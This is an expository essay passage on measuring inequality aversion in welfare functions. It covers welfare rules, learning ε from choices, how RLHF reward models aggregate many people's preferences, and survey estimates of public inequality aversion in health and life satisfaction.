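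This argument is good where resources are shared repeatedly and nobody can verify how much people need them. Elokda and colleagues concede that in many one-off problems Nash welfare ignores differences between people and allocates at random. Nash welfare also requires a choice of benchmark, which can change the winning policy just as the choice of ε did before. With a benchmark of (0, 0), it picks policy B. If the first person is entitled to 4 units whatever happens, the benchmark is (4, 0), the gains under A, B and C become (5, 1), (1, 4) and (0.2, 4.2), and A wins with a product of 5, against 4 for B and 0.84 for C.

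Like Nash welfare, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, prefer it for sharing grid capacity among homes with solar panels. The rule divides each person's gain over the benchmark by the largest gain they could have had, and picks the option whose smallest fraction is highest. Suppose the benchmark is zero for both people and the options are (10, 5), (6, 6) and (3, 10). Nash welfare picks the first, which has the largest product, 50. Each person could get at most 10, so the smallest fractions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the second.

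Matt and colleagues object that under Nash welfare, a grid upgrade meant to benefit a household can leave it with less than before, which discourages investment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this but needs a second reference point, the best each household could have had. Where we can compare people, as with survival chances, a rule that ignores the comparison leaves out information that most people would consider relevant.

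### The number that remains

Someone who accepts symmetry, monotonicity, separability, scale invariance and the Pigou–Dalton principle has to rank outcomes by a power mean whose parameter ε can be anywhere from zero to infinity. The axioms don't fix ε, so its value has to come from somewhere else. Cousins concludes that the theory doesn't single out an ideal concept of fairness, and connects the remaining freedom with the variety of human moral views.

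## What can be learned from choices and comparisons, in principle

The axioms don't determine ε, but the choices of someone who already decides for a group might reveal it. Pardeshi and colleagues treat this as a learning problem. A decision-maker ranks options by a weighted power mean of the utilities each option gives to the d people it affects. An analyst knows these utilities and sees the decision-maker's judgements, either as a score for each option or as choices between pairs of options. From these the analyst tries to infer ε, and the weights too if they are unknown.

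Companies that train language models, by contrast, don't know anybody's utilities. They collect comparisons from many people, each of whom judges only for themselves. Before they can apply any ε, they have to work out from these how well each option serves each person.

### What each choice rules out

Scores are the more informative kind of data. The power mean of an unequal outcome falls steadily as ε rises, so each score matches only one ε. If an official weighs two people equally and judges policy A, which gives them (9, 1), to be exactly as good as 3 for each, her ε must be 1. If she had said 1.8 for each, it would be 2.

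A choice between two options gives only a range:

| Choice offered | ε if she picks the first | ε if she picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) or B (5, 4) | Below 0.26 | Above 0.26 |
| A (9, 1) or C (4.2, 4.2) | Below 0.40 | Above 0.40 |
| B (5, 4) or C (4.2, 4.2) | Below 14.1 | Above 14.1 |

The three choices together can only place her ε in one of four ranges, one of which runs from 0.40 to 14.1. Better questions narrow the range quickly. If she prefers 3 for each to policy A, her ε is above 1, and if she prefers A to 1.8 for each, it is below 2. Offering her A or 2.25 for each then shows whether ε is above or below 1.5, and every further question of this kind can halve the range again. An analyst who works from past decisions can use only the choices that happened to come up.

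### Why few comparisons are enough

Three answers can form eight patterns, but only four fit any ε in the table. An official who prefers A to B (ε below 0.26) and C to A (ε above 0.40) isn't using a power mean with equal weights. Learning is possible because many patterns are impossible, so the answers an official has already given limit the answers she can give next.

The same counting works for larger groups. With equal weights, the preference between two options switches at most once as ε rises if there are two people, and at most d − 1 times if there are d. Pardeshi and colleagues give an example with six people in which it switches five times. Unequal weights allow up to 2d − 1 switches. If the weights are known, m comparisons therefore divide the possible values of ε into at most (2d − 1)m + 1 stretches, within each of which all the answers stay the same. But m answers can form 2^m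 patterns, which soon exceeds the number of stretches, so once m reaches about 2(log₂ d + 1), no value of ε can produce some of the patterns. That threshold is about 10 comparisons for a group of 18 and about 42 for a group of a million. The number of examples an analyst needs to predict new choices to a given accuracy grows in proportion to this threshold, and so only with log d.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with comparisons, growth with log d is unavoidable even though ε is a single number. They describe this as surprising. With scores and known weights there is no such growth, because each score matches only one ε.

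If the weights are unknown, the analyst must learn d − 1 more numbers. For any fixed ε, a choice shows only which of two weighted sums is larger, and the number of comparisons needed to fit the d weights is roughly proportional to d. If ε can also vary, this grows by a logarithmic factor to d log d.

These growth rates are a poor guide to how many choices an analyst needs in practice. Taken literally, the formula for 18 people with known weights requires about 4.2 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best achievable. In simulations, far fewer comparisons are enough.

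The guarantee also applies only to predictions, not to the value of ε. If all past and future choices resemble the one between B and C, an ε of 1 and an ε of 10 predict them equally well, so the analyst could predict every choice correctly without knowing which value is right.

### What noise adds

Decision-makers sometimes choose the option they would rank lower. If each recorded choice has the same probability ρ of being wrong, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The factor is about 1.6 when ρ is 10%, 4 when ρ is 25% and 25 when ρ is 40%.

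A more realistic model makes close calls harder. Pardeshi and colleagues set the probability of choosing x over y at

M(x)^τ / (M(x)^τ + M(y)^τ)

where M is the power mean and a larger τ means more reliable choices. With ε = 1 and τ = 10, an official picks B over A 98% of the time but B over C only 65% of the time. Unfortunately, the choices that would locate ε most precisely are between options she finds almost equally good, and those are the ones she gets wrong most often.

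Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on utilities that other researchers had estimated for 18 stakeholders of the food-donation nonprofit. They chose ε and the weights, generated noisy scores or comparisons from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the chosen values. The algorithm tries 71 values of ε between −2.5 and 4.5 and fits the weights for each.

With scores, the estimates of ε and of the weights approached the true values as the data grew and the noise fell. With comparisons, the weights again improved, but the estimates of ε varied more. The true ε in that test was 2.62, and the estimates were much more consistent when it was −0.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suspect that changes in ε affect the function's fit less when ε is above 1. This agrees with the example above, where no choice among A, B and C distinguishes an ε of 1 from an ε of 10.

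In another test, on fully artificial data, noise left only 71% of the training choices correct on average. The fitted functions still predicted more than 93% of the noiseless choices when the weights were known, but they did worse in larger groups when the weights were unknown. All these tests show that the method can work when its model of the decision-maker is right. They can't be used to learn the nonprofit's own ε, because the researchers supplied the value that the algorithm had to recover.

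### Curved utilities look like inequality aversion

The main obstacle is that the model takes the utilities as given. Suppose the true utilities are u, but the analyst records u^k for some positive number k. With k = 1/2, for example, a utility of 9 becomes 3 and a utility of 4 becomes 2. Everyone's options stay in the same order, and only the spacing changes. If the analyst now fits a power mean with exponent q to the recorded numbers, the score is

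(w₁(u₁^k)^q + … + w_d(u_d^k)^q)^(1/q) = [(w₁u₁^(kq) + … + w_du_d^(kq))^(1/(kq))]^k

The expression in square brackets is the power mean of the true utilities with exponent kq. Raising every score to the power k doesn't change the ranking. If the decision-maker's true exponent is p, the analyst's function therefore makes exactly the same choices when q = p/k. (At p = 0, the weighted product, both exponents are 0.) Since ε = 1 − p,

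fitted ε = 1 − (1 − true ε)/k

| True ε | Fitted ε if k = 1/2 | Fitted ε if k = 1 | Fitted ε if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

More data can't help, because the two functions agree on every possible choice. Asking the official to score outcomes doesn't help either if the official scores each one by naming an equal outcome that is just as good, because the analyst records those equal outcomes on the same distorted scale.

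The error can be large when the data are incomes. Suppose an official cares only about total utility, and each person's utility is the square root of their income. If an analyst treats income as utility, then k = 2 and the analyst reports an ε of 0.5 instead of 0. If utility were instead the logarithm of income, the analyst would report an ε of 1.

The fitted ε is below 1 exactly when the true ε is below 1, whatever k is. An analyst who is wrong only about the power can therefore still learn whether the official would accept leaving one person with nothing if another gained enough.

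Mistakes about one person's unit distort the inferred weights instead. If the analyst records the second person's utilities at ten times their true size, an official with ε = 0 will seem to give that person a tenth of the weight the official actually does. The stakeholder utilities in the food-donation data could contain this kind of mistake because they came from models fitted to pairwise comparisons, and one person's comparisons contain no information about how large their unit is relative to somebody else's.

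Pardeshi and colleagues list estimated utilities as a problem for future work. To separate curvature from inequality aversion, an analyst needs evidence about the shape of utility that doesn't come from the official's choices. People's choices between gambles might provide it, but Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about whether such choices measure wellbeing.

### Whether the decision-maker was maximising welfare

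The algorithm returns a best-fitting ε however the decision-maker actually chose. For example, an official who simply does what the first person wants might pick A over B, A over C and B over C. An analyst who assumes equal weights will conclude that her ε is below 0.26 and mistake her favouritism for a concern for efficiency. Letting the weights vary would allow the correct explanation, but these three choices fit both explanations.

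Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that using a wrongly specified model to imitate a decision-maker could raise ethical problems. They argue that the risk is smaller when the search is restricted to power means, because reasonable axioms support that family. This defence is weak because it assumes that the decision-maker ranked outcomes as an impartial person should under the axioms, and the worry is that they didn't. Economists who infer welfare weights from tax systems make the same assumption about governments.

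Contradictory choices, such as A over B together with C over A, can show that some officials aren't maximising welfare. An official who is biased but consistent would pass that test.

### How reward models combine many people's comparisons

To train a language model, developers often show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which scores responses, to many of these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

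The usual reward model follows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of response x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

A gap of 1 between the scores gives a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If a single person answered the same questions many times, making random mistakes in this way, fitting the formula to the answers would recover the differences between that person's utilities. Fitting it to many people's answers treats their disagreements as random mistakes about a shared opinion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the utility function of a "mythical" user.

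*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this procedure ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that it beats another response drawn at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the fit is as good as possible, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

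The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), direct preference optimization, a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, also ranks responses by Borda score.

The three policies can stand in for three responses. Suppose 49% of users have the first person's utilities (9, 5 and 4.2 for A, B and C) and 51% have the second person's (1, 4 and 4.2).

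| Response | Average utility | Borda score if people always pick what they prefer | Borda score if each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.92 | 0.49 | 0.506 |
| B | 4.49 | 0.50 | 0.531 |
| C | 4.20 | 0.51 | 0.463 |

If people always pick the response they prefer, the reward model ranks response C first, although C has the lowest average utility. If their choices follow the formula, it ranks B first. Response A has the highest average utility but ranks first in neither case.

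The procedure contains no ε, although B's win may look like a concern for fairness. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda score rewards broad acceptability over strong support. B does well because few people dislike it much compared with the alternatives. Critics object that the score favours bland responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people always pick what they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. This avoids comparing utilities between people, but it ignores how strongly they feel. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Omitting the grant helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students a great deal, but the reward model gives a higher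 score to responses that omit it.

The ranking by Borda score does match the ranking by average utility under some conditions. One sufficient condition, apart from technical details, is that people's departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because one group cares far more about the grant than about other topics.

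### Copies and strategic answers

Borda scores depend on which other responses are in the comparison, so they violate Arrow's independence condition. When people always pick what they prefer, adding a near-copy of A that everyone likes slightly less than A raises A's Borda score from 0.49 to 0.66 and moves it from last place to first, because A wins every comparison with its copy. Language models can word one answer in many ways, so they produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which responses count as close.

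Users can also gain by misreporting. In the same example without the copy, the first group gets C, its least favourite. If its members all claim to prefer B to A, B's Borda score rises to 0.745 and B wins instead of C.

Real reward models have a further weakness because they can't give each response an independent score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting reward model can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. This violates the Pareto condition, which almost any theory of group choice assumes.

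### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as "distortion", the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the response the method picks. A distortion of 2 means the best response would have given people twice the utility on average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utilities multiplied by a number β, where a higher β makes answers more reliable.

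If each person answers one question, they prove, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. Reward learning, when nothing else restricts what the trained model may do, never exceeds the square of this number. Here are both bounds for three values of β:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst-case distortion that no method can avoid | Upper limit for reward learning |
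|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The loss grows as people become more reliable, because mistakes contain information about intensity. If people pick each of two responses often, they probably don't care much which they get. Someone who almost never makes mistakes gives the same answers whether they prefer one response moderately or very strongly.

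The proof of the first bound uses a small group with intense preferences. With β = 5, suppose 1% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The other 99% get nothing from the special response and about 0.004 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority is slightly more likely to pick something else, so every comparison splits evenly and no method can tell from the comparisons which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.01, against about 0.0039 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.53.

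A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower of the two bounds. It is named after Nash equilibrium in game theory and is unrelated to Nash welfare. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, instead of giving each response a score.

The difference between the methods grows when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they usually do. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the worst-case distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. This happens because no single set of scores can match all the win rates, so the fitted scores are less accurate for pairs that people rarely compare. If the restriction forces the trained model to choose between the two responses in such a pair, it may pick the much worse one.

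These are worst cases, and more favourable assumptions give better results. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The response that the majority prefers in a pair then always has the higher average utility, so fitting scores to majority choices recovers the ranking by average utility. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, without assuming symmetry, this method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences to 8%, from 12% under standard reward learning.

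However, symmetry rules out the most concerning cases. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a large amount M. Standard reward learning favours the option however large M is, even though users lose an average of 29.3 when M = 100. A majority vote also wrongly favours the option, because the distribution of gains and losses is lopsided.

### Why one comparison per person hides inequality

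So far the aim has been to maximise average utility, with ε at 0. When ε is higher, we also need to know how utility is spread across people, and one comparison per person isn't enough for that. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response is better at any ε above 0. If each person compares the two responses once, the answers split evenly. They would also split evenly if both responses gave everyone 2 and people answered at random, but then the responses would be equally good at every ε.

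Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that this problem remains even if the analyst can choose the questions freely and ask as many people as needed. For example, in one population, half the people want formal responses, half want informal ones and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long responses, half want short ones and nobody cares about formality. Each person in either population is matched by someone with exactly the opposite taste, so every question splits both populations evenly. But a formal response of medium length sharply divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent.

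Asking each person two questions separates the populations:

| | Formal and long, or informal and short? | Formal and short, or informal and long? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants formal | First | First |
| Wants informal | Second | Second |
| Wants long | First | Second |
| Wants short | Second | First |

Each question still splits both populations evenly, but everyone in the first population gives the same answer twice, while nobody in the second does. To tell the populations apart, the analyst has to know which two answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues point out that developers typically don't keep that information. Some of the data needed for inequality-averse objectives may therefore have been collected and then lost when the identifiers were removed.

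Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes, not just its spread. One comparison is enough if people can also say whether their preference is strong. With that distribution, developers could estimate Nash welfare, or use an objective that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of utilities from the average. If the multiple is 2, however, the second objective ranks utilities of (1, 1) above (10, 2), although both people are worse off under (1, 1).

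Forced choices cause part of the difficulty, since a person with no preference must still pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in comparison data reflects lasting differences between people, indifference that forced choices conceal, or both. Adding an "about the same" option would separate indifference from lasting differences in simple cases. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

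### What the positive results assume

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can do so reliably, but the two papers make different assumptions about utility. Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of numerical features and each person by a list of weights on those features, so that a person's utility is the weighted sum. They also require every person's weights, treated as a vector, to have the same length.

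The method depends on that last requirement. The analyst asks each person about a random direction in the space of features, adds the direction to a running total if the answer is yes, and subtracts it if the answer is no. On average, each person's contribution points towards their tastes and has the same size as everyone else's, so the total points towards the average of all the tastes. Someone who cared twice as much about everything would give the same answers and contribute the same amount. The method is therefore correct only if everyone cares equally overall, which is an assumption about interpersonal comparability that the answers can't confirm.

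Another way to get more information is to ask people for their favourite of three options. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, in which a person who likes one option may be more likely to like another. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, however many people answer, but best-of-three questions can.

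The same pairwise results can occur with different three-way results, as an old example about buses shows. Suppose every pairwise comparison among three buses splits evenly. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each bus will be the favourite of about a third of them. If two of the buses are red and almost identical, the third is blue, and people mainly care about colour, the blue bus will be the favourite of about half and each red bus of about a quarter.

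Even then, the analyst can recover the distribution only after fixing the overall unit of utility and each person's general level of utility, since neither can be inferred from choices. The level can't be inferred because adding the same amount to a person's utility for every option changes none of their choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix the level by setting each person's average utility across the options to zero.

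This does no harm when the aim is to predict choices or maximise the average, but it matters for every ε above 0. Halpern and colleagues write that two comparisons per person would allow developers to optimise any social welfare function, but this holds only once someone has fixed the level and unit of everyone's utility. A person who will be badly off whichever response they get may make the same choices as someone who will be well off either way. To give priority to the first person, a developer would have to learn about their situation in some other way.

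## What people say in surveys

A comparison between two chatbot responses doesn't show how well off the person making it is. Survey researchers avoid this problem by describing two groups, stating how well off each one is in a common unit such as years of healthy life, and asking the respondent to choose a policy for the whole country. Because the analyst doesn't have to guess how well off each group is, a few answers are enough to calculate a value for ε.

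### Seven choices between two health programmes

In health research, the most common method is the benefit trade-off questionnaire. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told members of the public that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then chose between two government programmes seven times. Programme A always gave the richest fifth 7 more healthy years and the poorest fifth 3 more. Programme B always gave the richest fifth 3 more, but the number it gave the poorest fifth fell from 8 in the first choice to 2 in the last. Each time, respondents could pick A, pick B or call them equally good.

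In the second choice both programmes add ten years in total. A person who cares only about the total prefers B in the first choice, is indifferent in the second and prefers A after that. A person who is averse to inequality keeps choosing B for longer. The later they switch to A, the more total health they are willing to give up and the higher their ε.

Suppose a respondent picks B when it gives the poorest fifth 4 years and A when it gives them 3. Researchers assume that this person would be indifferent halfway between, at 3.5 years. Programme A leaves the two groups with 81 and 65 healthy years, and this version of B leaves them with 77 and 65.5. The respondent's ε is the value at which the two outcomes score the same:

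81^(1−ε) + 65^(1−ε) = 77^(1−ε) + 65.5^(1−ε)

Solving for ε gives 10.95. The welfare weight of a small gain to the poorest fifth, relative to the same gain to the richest fifth, is the better-off level divided by the worse-off level, raised to the power ε. Here that is (74/62)^10.95, or about 6.9, so one more healthy year for the poorest fifth counts as much as nearly seven for the richest.

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, used the same programmes and starting levels and list the ε for each switching point:

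| Years B gives the poorest fifth when it is as good as A | Total years given up | ε | Weight on gains to the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.86 | 1.98 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.36 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.43 | 3.72 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.95 | 6.94 |
| 3 | 4 | Infinity | Infinite |
| Below 3 | More than 4 | None | None |

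Among 244 respondents in England, the median ε was 10.95. The researchers used the median because some respondents had an infinite ε, which leaves the mean undefined. About 51% of the sample fell between the extremes, while 3% cared only about total health and 16% favoured the richest fifth.

Another 27% picked B even when the poorest fifth gained no more from it than from A. Some of them still picked it in the last choice, where both groups do worse under B (77 and 64 years) than under A (81 and 65). Philosophers call this levelling down. No power mean ranks outcomes this way, so no value of ε describes these respondents.

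The estimate of 10.95 looks more precise than it is. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95 because random resampling kept putting the median respondent in the same row of the table. But a person in that row, who switches between 4 and 3 years, could have any finite ε above 7.43. Robson and colleagues give the example of choosing between two reminder schemes for bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder adds 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, while a reminder targeted at poorer areas adds 3,850 but reduces inequality. The targeted scheme is better if ε is above 8. The estimate of 10.95 therefore favours it, but the median answer is also consistent with an ε of 7.5, which would favour the universal reminder.

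### The same answer, different values of ε

Researchers have since adapted the questionnaire for several other countries. Yang, Katumba and colleagues interviewed a national sample in Uganda (*Incorporating Concern for Health Equity Into Resource Allocation Decisions*, 2022). Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues asked Australians about gaps in life expectancy between the richest and poorest fifths, between Indigenous and other Australians, and between cities and rural areas (*Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality*, 2025).

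Two teams surveyed people in the United States. In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (2025), Slejko, Ricci and colleagues described the worse-off group by several kinds of social disadvantage and admitted only people who answered practice questions correctly. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (2026), Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson compared rich and poor and screened respondents much less. Horn, Norheim and Barra's Norwegian survey, *Inequality Aversion in Health*, used no social labels and had each person answer two sets of questions with different starting gaps.

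| Study | Groups and starting levels | Sample used | Median ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robson and colleagues, England | Richest and poorest fifths, 74 and 62 healthy years | 244 | 10.95 |
| Yang and colleagues, Uganda | Richest and poorest fifths, face-to-face interviews | 165 | 14.70 |
| Boujaoude and colleagues, Australia | Richest and poorest fifths, life expectancy of 85 and 80 | 2,422 | 27.16 |
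| Slejko and colleagues, United States | Better-off and worse-off fifths, 69 and 59 healthy years | 1,290 | 12.12 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, United States | Richest and poorest fifths, 72 and 58 healthy years | 440 | 9.1 |
| Horn and colleagues, Norway | Unlabelled groups, two different starting gaps | 946 | 3.52 |
| Robson and colleagues, Netherlands | Unlabelled groups, then richest and poorest fifths, 74 and 62 healthy years | 472 | 5.36 |

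The English survey and both American ones offered the same two programmes, and the median respondent gave the same answer in all three, switching between 4 and 3 years. Their values of ε differ only because the starting levels differ, and the same answer implies a higher ε when the gap between the groups is narrower. The better-off group had 1.24 times as many healthy years as the worse-off group in the survey that found an ε of 9.1, 1.19 times as many in the one that found 10.95 and 1.17 times as many in the one that found 12.12. The table therefore does not rank countries by how much they care about equality.

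The Australian survey shows this effect most clearly, because the same team asked the public about all three gaps. The median answer fell in the same category each time, but it implied an ε of 27.16 for the gap between the richest and poorest fifths, 17.73 for the gap between Indigenous and other Australians (74 and 82 years), and 31.70 for the gap between rural areas and cities (79 and 83 years). The corresponding weights were much closer together, at 5.19, 6.15 and 4.79. Boujaoude and colleagues suspect that respondents pay little attention to the size of the starting gap, and Slejko and colleagues raise the same worry about their own results.

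A person with a stable ε would give up more total health to help the worse off when the gap is wide than when it is narrow. In Norway, the same people answered both sets of questions, but the resulting values of ε did not agree convincingly. Horn and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to inequality may not be constant in either relative or absolute terms, in which case neither the Atkinson nor the Kolm family describes it. But people who ignored the starting levels and followed a rule of thumb would produce the same mismatch.

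The Dutch result reflects a different answer, since the starting levels were the same as in England. The median Dutch respondent switched one step earlier, between 5 and 4 years. That step roughly halves ε, from 10.95 to 5.36, and reduces the weight on gains to the poorest fifth from about 6.9 to 2.6.

### Inequality between whom

*How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 British studies. Eight found aversion to inequality in lifetime health, five had mixed results and two found none. Their estimates of ε range from 0 to 28.9. The highest comes from interviews in York that compared life expectancies of 73 and 78, again a narrow gap. It implies a weight of about 6.8, nearly the same as the English study's.

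Aversion was generally stronger when researchers described the groups as rich and poor, or by social class, than when they used neutral labels. Respondents may have wanted to compensate poor people for their poverty as well as for their worse health. If so, they were giving the poor a larger personal weight w, not showing a higher ε.

The Dutch survey was designed to separate the two. Respondents first chose between programmes for "Group H" and "Group L", and then faced the same choices with the groups labelled as the richest and poorest fifths. The median ε was 5.36 both times. About 52% of people gave the same answer twice, 31% gave up more total health once they knew that the worse-off group was poor, and 18% gave up less. The labels made little difference to most people in that sample, although everyone saw the unlabelled version first, so some may simply have repeated their earlier answers.

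People often show much weaker aversion to inequality when questions are asked in other formats. In one study covered by McNamara and colleagues, respondents valued five more years for a person who would otherwise die at 60 only 1.37 times as highly as for one who would otherwise die at 80. That corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. In another, 92% said a poor patient with a life expectancy of 70 and a rich one with a life expectancy of 85 should have equal priority for treatment.

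Some respondents also agreed with principles that conflict. A citizens' council advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. Sixty per cent of the council's members wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, yet 83% agreed that resources should go where they would do the most for the population as a whole.

The international evidence is similarly mixed. Cadham and Prosser's *Eliciting Trade-Offs Between Equity and Efficiency* reviewed 77 papers covering 29 countries and found clear evidence of inequality aversion in 39, mixed evidence in 33 and none in 4. We can be fairly confident that many people would give up some total health for a more equal distribution, but much less confident about how much they would give up.

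### What confusion does to the answers

Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E-learning and health inequality aversion*, suspected that many respondents who seemed to favour levelling down had not noticed what they were giving up. They invited 60 residents of York to day-long events and randomly assigned them to a paper questionnaire or an interactive one. The interactive version had a slider and showed how each setting would affect total health and the gap between the groups being compared. All the participants answered once, watched an animated debate between characters with rival views of fairness, and answered again.

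Of the people who answered on paper, 76% initially gave a strict egalitarian answer, meaning that they looked only at the poorest fifth or favoured levelling down, and 21% did so after the video. In the interactive group, 23% gave such an answer before the video, and the video made no significant difference. The median paper respondent had no ε value before the video and an ε of 10.9 after it, while the median in the interactive group was 5.4. Presentation therefore mattered at least as much as any difference between England and the Netherlands.

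Neither form of help was neutral. In the video, the character who argued for levelling down was called a "Socialist", and a "pragmatic" character who favoured a compromise had the last and longest speech. The slider started at the end that favours the rich, and 27% of the interactive group gave pro-rich answers before the video, compared with none of the paper group. No group filled in the paper questionnaire twice without watching the video, so part of the change may come from answering a second time. Cookson and colleagues say that the values people give after such help are not necessarily closer to the truth.

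Careless answers also distort the results. In the American survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, only 440 of 965 people gave answers with a single clear switching point. Of those 440, 132 picked A all seven times and 154 picked B all seven times, which together is 65% of the usable sample. Some of them may hold extreme views, but picking the same letter every time is also the quickest way to finish.

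In the survey by Slejko and colleagues, which included practice questions, only 27% of people gave such answers. It found that 88% of Americans were averse to inequality, compared with 66% in the less strictly screened survey. Among the 104 people who spent at least fifteen minutes on the less strictly screened survey, not counting the video, the median answer corresponds to an ε of about 4.5 instead of 9.1.

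Robson and colleagues found the same pattern in the Netherlands, where they tested whether respondents could read a graph and understood the task. Among those who did badly, 18% picked A every time and 20% picked B every time. Among those who did best, 1% always picked A and 5% always picked B.

However, screening can make a sample less representative. The Dutch researchers left 629 of their 1,101 respondents out of the main estimate, and older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be excluded. Reweighting the rest by age, sex and education corrects for these differences only if they share the views of the people who were left out.

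A systematic search in January 2024 found 115 studies of trade-offs between equity and efficiency in health, but only 29 of them examined validity, reliability or framing. Most of the studies that tested validity or reliability reported acceptable results. Ten studies tested whether framing or similar effects changed people's answers, and only five found no significant effect.

### Asking about life satisfaction

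Years of healthy life are only part of how well a person's life goes. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked instead about life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 UK adults for them in August 2025.

Respondents first rated their own lives and saw how answers are distributed across the population. They then judged how important it is to raise another person's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The researchers set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100. For each higher step, respondents moved a dial between 0 and 100. The median answers were:

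| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Under a power mean, the value of a small gain to a person at level u is proportional to u^(−ε), so a plot of the logarithm of the value against the logarithm of the level should be a straight line with a slope of −ε. Fitting such a line to the seven steps that respondents could rate gave an ε of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. At that value, a gain to a person at 3 should count about 1.7 times (3^0.48) as much as a gain to a person at 9. The median answers give a ratio of 83/49, also about 1.7.

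An ε of 0.48 is modest but can change decisions. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with an equally costly one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Without weights, the second policy is better. With the median weights, the first is better, scoring 100,000 to the second's 75,000.

Many respondents found the task hard. Among the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all, ε was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said they made complete sense. Similarly, ε was −0.09 among people who found the questions very difficult and 0.51 among those who found them very easy. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value, which amounts to an ε of zero.

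In the health surveys, inattentive people often picked the same programme every time and so appeared to hold extreme views. Here they set every dial to a similar value and so appeared not to care about inequality. Confusion therefore doesn't always bias results in the same direction, and researchers can't correct for it without knowing which answer to their question is easiest to give. Layard and Oparina think that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion. If so, the public's ε is probably closer to 0.6 by this method. However, an estimate that excludes confused respondents would give less weight to the views of less educated people, who were more likely to find the questions unclear.

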